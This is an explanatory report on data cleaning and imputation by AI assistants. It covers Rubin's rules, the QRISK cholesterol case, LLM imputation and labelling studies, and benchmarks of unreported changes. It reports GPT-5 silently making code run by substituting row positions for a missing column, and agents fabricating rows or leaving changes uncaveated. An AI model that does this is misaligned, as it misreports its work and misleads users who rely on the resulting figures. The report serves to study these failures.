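Multiple imputation starts by fitting a model that predicts the missing column from the others. That model is itself an estimate, so the software first draws a plausible version of its coefficients and then uses them to draw a value for each gap. It repeats this M times, which produces M complete datasets that agree on every observed cell and differ in the filled ones. The analyst runs the same analysis on each and pools the results by what statisticians call Rubin's rules. If Q₁ to Q_M are the estimates and SE₁ to SE_M are their standard errors, then

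- pooled estimate: Q̄ = (1/M) Σ Qᵢ
- variance within datasets: Ū = (1/M) Σ SEᵢ²
- variance between datasets: B = (1/(M − 1)) Σ (Qᵢ − Q̄)²
- total variance: T = Ū + (1 + 1/M)B

Ū is the ordinary uncertainty from surveying a limited number of people. B is the extra uncertainty from not knowing the missing values, and the 1/M term accounts for the limited number of draws.

Suppose five filled datasets give average incomes of 2,400, 2,450, 2,500, 2,550 and 2,600, each with a standard error of 100. The pooled estimate is 2,500. The average variance within the datasets (Ū) is 10,000, and the variance between the five estimates (B) is 6,250. The total variance (T) is 10,000 + 1.2 × 6,250 = 17,500, so the pooled standard error is about 132 and the 95% interval runs from about 2,225 to 2,775. An analyst who had only the third dataset would report 2,304 to 2,696 and could not tell from that file that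 the interval was too narrow.

Computing B, the variance between imputations, requires at least two filled versions of the data. An assistant that returns one cleaned file with a single value in each gap has therefore removed information needed to calculate a correct interval, even if its guesses were sensible. It could instead leave the blanks in place and impute the values as part of the analysis.

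For data filled in only once, *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model* (D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler, 2023) recommends the bootstrap, which resamples the original rows many times and repeats both the fill and the analysis each time. The variation between the repeats gives the right standard error for a regression slope. The bootstrap has to start from the file with its gaps, so a user who doesn't know which cells were filled can't use it. The paper also shows that single fills don't always make standard errors too small, as the usual warning says. In its example, which fills a predictor, the software's default variance for the slope was 0.029 but the true variance was about 0.02, so the reported interval was too wide.

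Standard versions of multiple imputation assume MAR. Sterne and colleagues warn that when the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself (MNAR, missing not at random), multiple imputation can produce as much bias as dropping incomplete rows, or more. The remedy is the kind of what-if analysis described earlier. For example, if the 70% of people who reported an income average 2,500, and the other 30% average 20% more than that, the true average is 2,650.

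Trained researchers often leave out details of how they filled in missing values too. Sterne and colleagues found 59 articles published in four leading medical journals between 2002 and 2007 that had used multiple imputation. Only 22 gave the number of filled datasets, and five listed the variables in the imputation model.

### Why the imputation model must include the outcome

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether blood pressure predicts heart disease, but some blood pressure readings are missing. If it does, people who later developed heart disease probably had higher readings, so their imputed readings should also be higher on average. An imputation model that leaves out heart disease fills in similar values for patients with and without the disease, which makes the association look weaker than it is.

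D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues derive the size of this effect in a constructed example where an outcome Y rises by 2 for each unit of X, and 37.5% of the X values are missing. Whether X is missing depends only on a third column, which also helps to predict X. They compare filling in X with fixed predictions and with random draws, each with and without Y in the imputation model.

| How the missing X values are filled | Variance of X (true: 1.25) | Covariance with Y (true: 2.5) | Slope (true: 2) |
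|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction that ignores Y | 0.875 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| Prediction that uses Y | 1.175 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Random draw that ignores Y | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Random draw that uses Y | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Filling in fixed predictions that ignore Y multiplies both the variance and the covariance by 0.7, so the errors cancel in the slope. Random draws correct the variance, but the scatter they add is unrelated to Y, so the covariance stays too low and the slope falls to 1.4. Including Y in the model corrects the covariance as well. The common advice to include the outcome therefore applies to random draws, including multiple imputation. With fixed predictions, including the outcome introduces a bias.

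A model that uses the outcome to fill in a missing predictor learns how the two are related from the complete rows and applies that relationship to the incomplete ones, so it doesn't assume the result. Leaving the outcome out makes the much stronger assumption that people with the same values in the other columns have the same expected predictor value, whatever their outcome.

*Missing Data in Clinical Research*, a tutorial for physicians, also warns that omitting the outcome from the imputation model usually biases the estimated effects toward zero. In the simulations in *Outcome-sensitive multiple imputation*, most methods had low bias when values were missing completely at random (MCAR) or missing at random (MAR), but omitting the outcome was one of two exceptions. Analysing only the complete rows often gave the least bias in these simulations.

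An AI assistant usually cleans the file before the user has chosen an analysis, so it doesn't know which column will be the outcome. This matters because a cleaned file can be suitable for one analysis but not another. The first fill in the table, for example, gives the correct slope but a variance that is 30% too small.

### How QRISK lost the effect of cholesterol

British doctors use the QRISK score to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers, led by Julia Hippisley-Cox, derived it from the records of about 1.28 million general-practice patients. One predictor was the ratio of total cholesterol to HDL ("good") cholesterol, which was not recorded for about 70% of patients. The researchers filled in the missing ratios by multiple imputation.

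Cholesterol had practically no effect in the model published in The BMJ's *Derivation and validation of QRISK, a new cardiovascular disease risk score* (2007). In the letters that followed, critics pointed out that its hazard ratio, the factor by which the rate of disease multiplies for each one-point rise in the predictor, was 1.001. A patient whose cholesterol ratio was four points higher would therefore have a rate of disease only 0.4% higher, which contradicted decades of research.

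The developers then analysed only the patients with complete records and found hazard ratios of 1.20 for women and 1.25 for men. For a man, a four-point difference now multiplied the rate by about 2.4. When they revised the imputation, the effect of cholesterol also rose to a plausible size.

Sterne and colleagues name two main causes. The original imputation left out the outcome, so it gave patients who later developed heart disease cholesterol values no higher than those of similar patients who stayed well. The researchers also imputed total cholesterol and HDL separately and then divided one by the other. When an imputed HDL value is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large. For example, 5.5 divided by 0.1 is 55, while ordinary ratios are in single figures. A few such values are enough to flatten an estimated slope. *Multiple imputation for an incomplete covariate that is a ratio* found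 the same problem with ratios in a separate English health study, where the standard version of imputing the two components separately and then dividing pulled the estimate much closer to zero, even though only 9% of the ratios were missing.

One critic suspected that the imputation had also made body mass index and social deprivation look more important than they were. That would fit the earlier example of age and income, where part of the filled column's effect showed up in a related column instead.

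The complete records were not a representative sample either. Among women, 7.9% of those with no recorded ratio had a cardiovascular event within ten years, compared with 4.0% of those with one. Among men, the figures were 10.9% and 4.9%. This difference alone would be a reason to distrust the complete-case result, but the revised imputation gave a similar result.

The correction took about three weeks from the date of the journal issue. Readers could catch the error because the researchers had stated that they imputed the values and because cholesterol was already known to matter. A user of an AI assistant may lack both kinds of information. If a company's file wrongly showed that late deliveries had no effect on whether customers came back, nobody would have decades of trials to compare it with.

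### When a language model supplies the values

An assistant can fill in a missing value from its general knowledge instead of using a formula. For example, it can read a row such as "51 years old, full-time, one clinic visit" and propose an income. This works very well when the answer hardly varies, as when the city is "Lyon" and the country is missing. It is less reliable for an opinion or an income, because people with the same recorded details give different answers.

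Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models fill such gaps by the standards statisticians apply to imputation. Their main comparison used 140 opinion questions from 14 rounds of a Pew Research Center panel of US adults. For each question, they sampled 500 people who had answered, deleted half of the answers and had each method fill them in. They did this with answers deleted completely at random (MCAR), and with the chance of deletion depending on political ideology (MAR) or on the answer itself (MNAR). They then estimated how ideology varied with the answer, and checked whether the estimate's 95% interval contained the figure from everyone who had answered.

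Some models were given only a description of the respondent ("zero-shot"). Others were also given 10 or 100 similar respondents from the same survey, with their real answers. Each model gave a probability for every possible answer, and the researchers drew five filled-in answers from those probabilities. The standard method was multiple imputation by predictive mean matching, which finds people with similar predicted answers and copies one person's real answer.

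| Method | Coverage, MCAR | Coverage, MAR | Coverage, MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, zero-shot | 64% | 60% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b, zero-shot | 76% | 65% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 examples | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Standard multiple imputation | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| Complete cases only | 96% | 91% | 89% |

Leaving out people with missing answers gave more trustworthy intervals than either zero-shot model in every setting. It also gave smaller typical errors when answers were missing completely at random (MCAR) or missing at random (MAR). An assistant that fills gaps from general knowledge, with no examples from the file, can therefore leave the user worse off than if it had done nothing.

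The comparison is less one-sided when the model is given examples. Under MNAR, gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples had a median error of 0.048, against 0.062 for complete cases, and its errors were close to those of standard multiple imputation throughout. The design also somewhat favored complete cases, because under MNAR the chance of a gap depended only on the predictor, and dropping rows doesn't bias a regression under that exception, as described earlier. But Holtdirk and colleagues deliberately chose the questions for which dropping rows under MNAR did the most harm.

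The models' results also depended on the subject. Across the 14 rounds, coverage for standard multiple imputation never fell below 86%, while the models' coverage with 100 examples fell as low as 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The weakest rounds were about race and about gender and leadership. On one question, whether ambition helps or hurts a woman's chances of a top job, Qwen's intervals contained the right figure in 19 of 100 repeated MCAR trials, compared with 93 for the standard method. On another, about how often people see doctored videos, Qwen did slightly better than the standard method. A user can't easily tell in advance how well a model will do on their question.

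The study used open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters, and Holtdirk and colleagues accept that larger ones might do better. It also covers only one kind of estimate, with missing values in one column at a time.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

The method of filling in missing values that matches the most hidden answers can misrepresent the group as a whole. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain profile say yes and 40% say no. Filling in "yes" for all of them is the most accurate choice, at 60%, but it makes the group look unanimous. Drawing answers at random in those proportions is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but it reproduces the 60–40 split.

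Holtdirk and colleagues found this with TabPFN, a model pretrained on tables. Under MAR, coverage was 33% when TabPFN filled each gap with its most likely answer, and 89% when it drew an answer at random using its predicted probabilities. Filling gaps with the column's most frequent answer gave coverage of about 28%. A method based on decision trees had the best scores for predicting individual answers under MCAR and MAR, but its coverage was only 80% and 85%, respectively. Under MNAR, the ranking of ten methods by that prediction score was almost unrelated to their ranking by error (a rank correlation of 0.01).

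Asking a model the same question several times gives the variation that Rubin's rules need only if the answers vary when the model doesn't know. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested this on reading-comprehension questions, not tables. He asked gpt-4o-mini each of 400 questions ten times, with the relevant passage and with some or all of it removed. In 41 cases, the model answered correctly with the passage and gave a consistent wrong answer without it. When asked only what "AFC" stands for, it repeatedly named Asian football's governing body, although the missing passage was about American football.

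If a model filled in the same values every time, the variance between the completed datasets (B) would be zero, and the pooled interval would not reflect the uncertainty in those values. Among the 148 questions that depended most clearly on the passage, accuracy without it was 5%, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the replies on average. The answers varied more overall as more text was removed, so repeated sampling provides some information, but agreement between the answers is weak evidence that they are right.

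### Studies that favour language models

Several studies had more favourable results. In one by Kim and Lee, described by Holtdirk and colleagues, language models fine-tuned on survey data predicted missing answers better than standard multiple imputation, including when answers were missing not at random (MNAR). In another, by Ji and colleagues, a model that looked up similar respondents matched or beat conventional methods. Both studies mainly measured how well the model predicted individual answers, so they don't establish that intervals calculated from the filled data are valid.

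Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, used a survey of 946 Florida residents about preparing for Hurricane Milton. They removed whole blocks of questions in an MNAR pattern, as happens when the worst-affected people skip a section. Their best language-model method, which organised the evidence around a psychological theory of how people respond to threats, had a typical error of 1.439, about 4% below the 1.496 of the best conventional method. Its average bias was −0.121, compared with −0.631 for a conventional method based on decision trees.

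This is a real but narrow advantage in a setting where standard multiple imputation is not guaranteed to work. Accuracy is also the right test for some purposes. An aid agency deciding which households to phone first needs the best guess for each household, not a valid confidence interval for the state.

Even for that purpose, the small average bias was misleading. Wang and colleagues found that it hid large errors in opposite directions for different groups. The models' values were systematically too low for people with at least two of four disadvantages: a low income, minority status, renting their home or a health problem.

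## What happens when an assistant invents a column or a category label?

When an assistant fills a gap, it works within a column that somebody designed and partly completed, but it can also add a column of data that nobody collected or sort real answers into categories that nobody defined.

### A stand-in for a missing column

Suppose a shop owner asks which products earn the most profit, but the file has sales and no costs. An assistant could assume a 30% margin, create a "profit" column and answer the question. That column is sales multiplied by 0.3, so the product with the highest sales always appears the most profitable. The assistant should instead tell the owner that the file lacks the costs needed to calculate profit.

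*AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a simple test by Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders. A short script loaded a table and tried to add 1 to a column called "index_value", which didn't exist. Twiss sent the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for finished code without commentary. GPT-4 usually flagged the column as probably missing or added a check for it. In nine of ten trials, GPT-4.1 printed the table's actual column names so the user could check them. GPT-5 made the code run every time by adding 1 to each row's position in the table instead.

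The resulting column holds ordinary whole numbers and the script finishes normally, but the numbers only record the order of the rows. If the file is sorted by date, the column will correlate with anything that rises or falls over time.

This was a small test of one faulty script. A result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 70%, and OpenAI has since replaced these models. The ban on commentary also removed the usual place for a model to report a problem, although GPT-4.1's code still showed the user which columns existed. The name "index_value" also strongly suggests using the row's position, which programmers call its index. A missing "blood_pressure" column would not suggest a substitute in this way. The test shows that a capable model can create a substitute for a missing column without telling the user, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary data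 cleaning. Twiss blames training that rewards models for producing code that users accept.

### Merged and guessed categories

Changing a set of categories is often good cleaning. In one exercise in the Third Bit lesson, a table appears to contain more provinces than Canada has because stray spaces make the same code look like two. Removing the spaces merges the duplicate categories.

Merging groups becomes a problem when the groups differ. Suppose a survey asks 100 people in each of two towns whether they support a new road, and the cleaning script changes "don't know" to "no" so that the column has only two values.

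| | Yes | No | Don't know | "No" after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 45 | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| South | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

South had more than three times as many opponents as North, but the cleaned file shows more opponents in North. The row count is unchanged and no cell is blank, so checks for missing data would not catch the error. Nobody can undo the merge from the cleaned file, because it no longer distinguishes the 15 people who said no from the 40 who had no opinion. Renaming "no" to "against" would have been harmless, because each original answer would still have its own label.

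An assistant can also replace unknown values with the most common category. Third Bit describes a set of collision records in which 40% have no weather entry, and a model suggests filling the gaps with "Clear", the most common value. But police may be more likely to leave the form incomplete in bad weather, when they are busy at the scene. If 80% of the recorded collisions happened in clear weather but only half of the unrecorded ones did, the true share of clear-weather collisions is 68%, while the filled column gives 88%.

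A catch-all such as "Other" has a similar effect. It makes a chart easier to read, but it pools small groups that may have nothing in common. An average for "Other" may not describe any of them. Third Bit calls pooling categories a research decision because it changes the population under study.

### Free text turned into categories

In the earlier survey example, the script labelled a person who "helps at uncle's shop" as "informal". A language model can do this for thousands of descriptions in minutes. Each label is a judgement, but the new column looks as if the respondents had chosen the categories themselves.

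The effect of wrong labels depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly informal jobs that the model labels informal. Specificity is the share of all other jobs that it correctly leaves out. If p is the true share of informal jobs, then

observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The first term counts the informal jobs that the model labels correctly, and the second counts the other jobs that it mislabels as informal. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same formula for language models that grade answers.

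With both rates at 0.9, a true share of 10% appears as 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. Although 90% of all labels are correct, half of the jobs labelled informal are not actually informal. The problem is worse for rarer categories, and a true share of 1% appears as 10.8%.

Now compare a region where 10% of jobs are informal with one where 20% are. They appear as 18% and 26%. Subtracting one observed share from the other cancels the constant (1 − specificity), which leaves

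observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap.

Here the factor is 0.8, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. As long as both regions have the same error rates and the model does better than chance, the gap shrinks but keeps its direction. An analyst who still finds a difference can be fairly confident the difference is real.

### Errors that differ between groups

That reassurance no longer holds if the model makes more mistakes in one region than in the other, perhaps because people there describe their work in a dialect it handles badly. Sensitivity is 0.9 throughout the table below.

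| Specificity (A, B) | True shares (A, B) | Observed shares (A, B) | Gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 10%, 20% | 18%, 26% | 10 points becomes 8 |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 20%, 20% | 26%, 34% | 0 points becomes 8 |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 10%, 20% | 36%, 26% | 10 points becomes −10 |

The constant no longer cancels, so part of the observed gap comes from a difference in error rates. This can make a gap appear where none exists or reverse the direction of a real one.

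An AI annotator's labels can be highly accurate overall and still bias a study's result. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patients, some of whom took a new antibiotic, with an AI annotator reading their notes for side effects. The drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0 on the log-odds scale. An annotator that flipped 15% of labels at random reduced the estimate to 0.62. Another was 93.6% accurate but reduced the estimate to 0.37, making the drug look much safer than it was, because it missed a quarter of the side effects among patients on the drug and almost none among the others. A third, with 93.8% accuracy, mostly missed side effects in the comparison group and raised the estimate to 1.43.

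It is less clear how often real models behave like this. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found gaps between labels for African American Vernacular English and Standard American English in all 19 models it tested. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual human raters on three datasets, and found fairly similar error rates across the raters' demographic groups. None of its 21 tests for a difference was significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest gap was on a dataset where the model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. The two papers can both be right, since they compared different groups, the first by how the text was written and the second by who rated it. Users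 therefore have more reason to worry about biased labels when the groups in their data write differently.

### A race column guessed from names

Sometimes the guessed column defines the groups themselves. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) studied the common research practice of inferring people's race from their names. They used 19,998 North Carolina voters whose self-reported race is in the voter file, so they could compare conclusions based on guessed labels with those based on the reported ones. They tested three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 7B) and conventional tools built on census or voter records.

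In the sample, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of about 53 points. With guessed labels, every tool understated the gap by 36% to 65%, so an analyst would have reported a gap of about 19 to 34 points.

A simplified case with two groups explains the shrinkage. Suppose a share a of the people labelled White are White, a share b of those labelled Black are Black, and the errors have nothing to do with party. Each labelled group's average is then a mixture of both true averages, and

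observed gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap.

If each labelled group is 80% correct, a gap of 53 points appears as 32. Errors can also be related to the outcome. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that conventional methods based on surname and address more often misclassify minorities as White in wealthier, more educated areas. That moves better-off minority members into the White group, which makes racial gaps look smaller.

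Another problem was that Haiku labelled only half of the voters, refusing or answering "Unknown" for most of the rest. It was right about 89% of those it labelled. The voters it called "Unknown" included many older Black voters, so the Black voters who remained were unusually young. White voters were actually 4.3 years older on average than Black voters, and Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues could attribute 4.4 of those years to the missing labels, because they knew everyone's true race.

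An assistant that filled Haiku's blanks with another tool's guesses would have corrected the age gap to within 0.11 years. But it would have made the party registration estimate worse, understating the gap by 26 points instead of 19.

The researchers also scored only four categories, none of which fitted the about 2,000 voters who reported being American Indian, multiracial or of some "Other" race. Conventional tools could still label these voters White or Black. Haiku sometimes answered "Middle Eastern", which was not one of the four categories.

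### How often guessed labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often conclusions change when a language model replaces human labellers. They used 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets. One task, for example, was to judge whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models, using five to seven wordings of the instructions for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in one group than in another", once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

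A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, or if a significant difference in the human labels disappeared or changed direction with the model's labels. The risk below is the average of the rate of false findings and the rate of missed or reversed ones.

| Source of labels | Risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 50% |
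| Llama, 8 billion | 37% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 31% |
| Labels assigned at random | 53% |

GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. It missed 32% of the differences they did show and reversed another 4%. The average risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on classifying the ideology or framing of tweets. High accuracy lowered the risk but didn't eliminate it. On one task, the risk was 50% despite a score of 93% on F1, a standard accuracy measure.

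Some of these disagreements are minor. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04, changing a few labels can push it past the usual cutoff of 0.05. Baumann and colleagues count that as a missed effect, even though the estimate has hardly changed. They found the highest error rates near that cutoff, but errors remained common far from it. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 40% on average.

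The choice of model can matter as much as the data. Yang and Wang had eight language models relabel Russian state television reports from a published study, which had found that the reports mentioned Russian officials more with good economic news than with bad. Some models reproduced this result, but two reversed it. In a trial of a reading programme for young children, scores from all eight models showed that the programme improved the children's writing, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using human graders. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to the human one. A user who receives labels from only one assistant can't see this variation.

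### When people disagree too

All the models Baumann and colleagues tested are now old, and their study treated human labels as the truth. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) dispute that assumption in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classify them. The three researchers also labelled the texts independently, using the same written instructions (the codebook).

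The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the seven clearer tasks, agreement among humans was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the human labels. On the seven harder tasks, human agreement fell to 0.28 and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. Model labels also differed most from human labels, and from each other, on the texts that people labeled differently. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement with most of the recent models rose too.

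This is good evidence that many apparent model errors come from vague categories. It doesn't refute Baumann and colleagues, who still found many wrong conclusions after removing texts on which their human labellers disagreed. They also found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. Nakamura and colleagues mainly measured agreement, and two labellers can agree with a third equally often while making errors in different groups. Their human benchmark was also low, as they acknowledge, because the coders had no training or practice round.

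The codebook result is more useful for data cleaning. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that human coders supplement written rules with training, discussion and shared conventions, while a model relies much more directly on the text. A user who types "clean this" usually supplies no rules, so the assistant has to decide both what "informal" means and which jobs are informal, and it may not report either decision.

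Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the analyst mark the texts that no rule can classify, then calculate the result twice, once with all of them in the category and once with none. If 150 of 1,000 job descriptions are clearly informal and another 100 could go either way, the share is between 15% and 25%, a range that a single column of labels would not show.

### Correcting the estimate with hand-labelled rows

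If the error rates are known, the misclassification formula can run backwards:

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With both rates at 0.9, an observed 18% gives (0.18 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 10%, which is the true share. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The analyst estimates the two rates by having people label some of the rows.

The correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If both rates were 0.6, the denominator would be 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the observed share would become an error of five points in the corrected share. The correction also goes wrong if the hand-labelled rows are easier or harder to classify than the rest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes this problem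 in content moderation.

Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct route and needs no error rates. People label a random sample of the rows, and the analyst measures how far the model's average is from theirs in that sample, then applies the difference to the whole file:

corrected share = model's share in all rows + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample).

Suppose a model labels 18% of 10,000 jobs as informal. In a random sample of 500, it labels 92 as informal (18.4%), while people label only 52 that way (10.4%). The model is 8 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected share for the full file is 18 − 8 = 10%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's average in a random sample and its average in the full file estimate the same quantity, so they cancel in expectation and leave the human average. The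 result is therefore right on average even if the model is badly biased. To compare groups, the analyst needs enough hand-labelled rows in each, since the model's bias may differ between them.

The gain is in precision, and it can be small. With 500 hand labels and a model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the corrected share has a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.3 for the hand labels alone. A refined version called PPI++ gives the model less weight when its labels are noisy, which lowers the standard error to about 1.1. Roughly 800 hand labels alone would be as precise, so the model's 10,000 labels add as much precision as about 300 more hand labels. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.98, the combination would be as precise as more than 2,000 hand labels.

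This arithmetic helps explain what Baumann and colleagues found when they tested 21 ways of using human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without any correction, left false findings at 30% or more. Confidence-driven inference, which is related to the method above, has people label the rows where the model is most likely to be wrong. With 100 human labels, it brought false findings down to about the intended 5%. Design-based supervised learning, another correction, also reduced false findings substantially. But the corrected estimates had wider intervals, and the rate of missed effects rose by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels and ignoring the model did best on average, at a risk of about 20%. The corrections should become more worthwhile as models become more accurate.

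Advice varies on how many rows to label by hand. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), 5% to 10% of the texts is sufficient in typical cases. A percentage can mislead, though, because precision depends mostly on the number of hand-labelled rows, and 5% of 1,000 rows is only 50. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) illustrates the problem in a study of job postings. If 13% of postings belong to a category and the model misses 55% of those, a random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 misses. The precision of the corrected estimate depends on those misses, and across ten subgroups they average fewer than two each.

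It also helps to keep the probabilities that a model can often give for each category, not just the final label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that doing so makes the corrected estimates more precise. In the North Carolina data, Pipal and colleagues used a method called BIRDiE, which works from probabilities instead of fixed labels and estimates race and party registration together. It needs no hand labels and came within 3 points of the true gap of 53, though it assumes that a name gives no further information about party once race and location are known. A cleaned file that stores only "Black" or "White" for each voter lacks the probabilities that BIRDiE needs.

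## How often do AI agents leave such changes unreported, and why?

No study appears to have measured how often AI assistants make silent changes in everyday use. Measuring this would require a large sample of ordinary cleaning requests, each with the original file, the cleaned file and the assistant's reply. Researchers could then list the differences between the two files and count how many the reply mentioned.

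Existing studies use test files with known faults. Most check whether the model got the right answer, not whether it told the user what it did. One benchmark from 2026 scores the two separately, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published some results on what their models leave out when they describe their own work.

### Scores on flawed tables

In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models answer questions about tables with faults in them. Twelve data scientists supplied clean tables of real data and questions about them, making 53 tasks. The researchers wrote programs that damaged up to 10% of a table's rows with one of five kinds of fault: blank cells, placeholders such as -1 or "TEST", implausible extremes, inconsistent formats, and logical contradictions such as an end time before the start time.

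Each task has a defined correct repair. For example, the model should leave out a taxi ride with a negative fare, but should calculate a missing body mass index from the person's height and weight. The models could run Python code and were told to watch for all five kinds of fault, an instruction few users would think to give. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine models.

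| Model, with code | Clean | Blanks | Placeholders | Extremes | Formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 51 | 55 | 83 | 79 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | 55 | 65 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 40 | 47 | 65 | 64 | 48 |

o4-mini answered every question correctly on clean tables and only about half of them when some cells were blank. When Gu and colleagues read through the models' work, they found that code let the models apply generic routines, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong with the table.

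These scores measure whether a model got the right answer, not whether it reported its changes to the data. A model would get full marks for dropping the right rows without mentioning it, and none for a wrong figure even if it warned the user about the blanks. The percentages are also not an estimate for current assistants, because the tested models date from 2025 and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

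Some missing values are harder for models to detect than others. In *Lost in the Pipeline*, Spreafico, Tassini and colleagues (2025) took 100 rows of US property data and replaced some values with empty cells, "nan", "Unknown" or -1. They pasted the table into a prompt and asked five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to fill in the missing values. All five found the ordinary blanks but had trouble with disguised ones such as -1 or a dash. A model that mistakes -1 for a real number won't report it as missing. The study used one small sample, and the models are now old.

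*DSAEval* (2026) tested 13 newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 641 problems drawn mostly from public datasets and textbooks. The models handled structured tables and routine analysis well but struggled more with images and text. However, the benchmark does not deliberately damage its files, and it scores reasoning, code and results without separately scoring whether a model tells the user about changes to the data.

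### A benchmark that scores caveats separately

DiscRun-Bench comes closest to measuring unreported changes. Chen and Arifuzzaman's *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* defines a failure as silent when no caveat accompanies the output. In its example, a file lists the companies in the S&P 500, a stock index of about 500 large US companies. Each row covers one date and has all of that date's companies in a single cell, separated by commas. An agent that kept only the first company in each cell would produce a normal-looking table of returns that followed one company instead of the index.

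The benchmark has ten groups of tasks, each built on different public data, such as river flows, company loans, Chicago food inspections and online sales. The agent gets raw files and has to produce data ready for analysis and a written answer. A program compares the data with the correct values. The files also contain hazards, which are features that could mislead someone. To check whether the agent flagged each hazard, the program examines the data the agent produced and searches its written answer for key phrases.

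Chen and Arifuzzaman sort failures into 13 codes. These are the ones closest to silent changes:

| Failure | Meaning | Can count towards the caveat rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent source drop | The agent leaves out an input source | Yes |
| Undeclared partial coverage | The output covers only part of the data | Yes |
| Undeclared disagreement | Two sources conflict and the user isn't told | Yes |
| Unconverted unit | Values stay in the wrong unit | Yes |
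| Format mismatch | A file doesn't have the layout its documentation describes | Yes |
| Survivorship bias | The data omit cases that dropped out, such as companies that left the index | Yes |
| Fabricated rows | The agent adds rows that are in no source | No |

The caveat rate is the share of relevant hazards that the agent flagged, not the share of its own changes that it disclosed. An agent could warn that a file has gaps, then fill them without saying so. Fabricated rows don't count towards the rate, because Chen and Arifuzzaman don't expect an agent to catch its own fabrications.

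Each group of tasks has one version with no hint, and most of the other versions have prompts that point to a particular hazard. An agent that flags a hazard only when the prompt names it can deal with the hazard but doesn't find it unaided. Some tasks also include a generic request to "clean and prepare this data for analysis", and some add documentation about the data.

A run passes only if its data is correct and it includes the required caveats. On the 23 versions with hints and a specific request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 70%, Claude Haiku 4.5 57%, GPT-4o-mini 9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0%. The last two scores are weak evidence about disclosure because most of those models' runs didn't produce a valid answer. Flash-Lite typically stopped after two or three steps.

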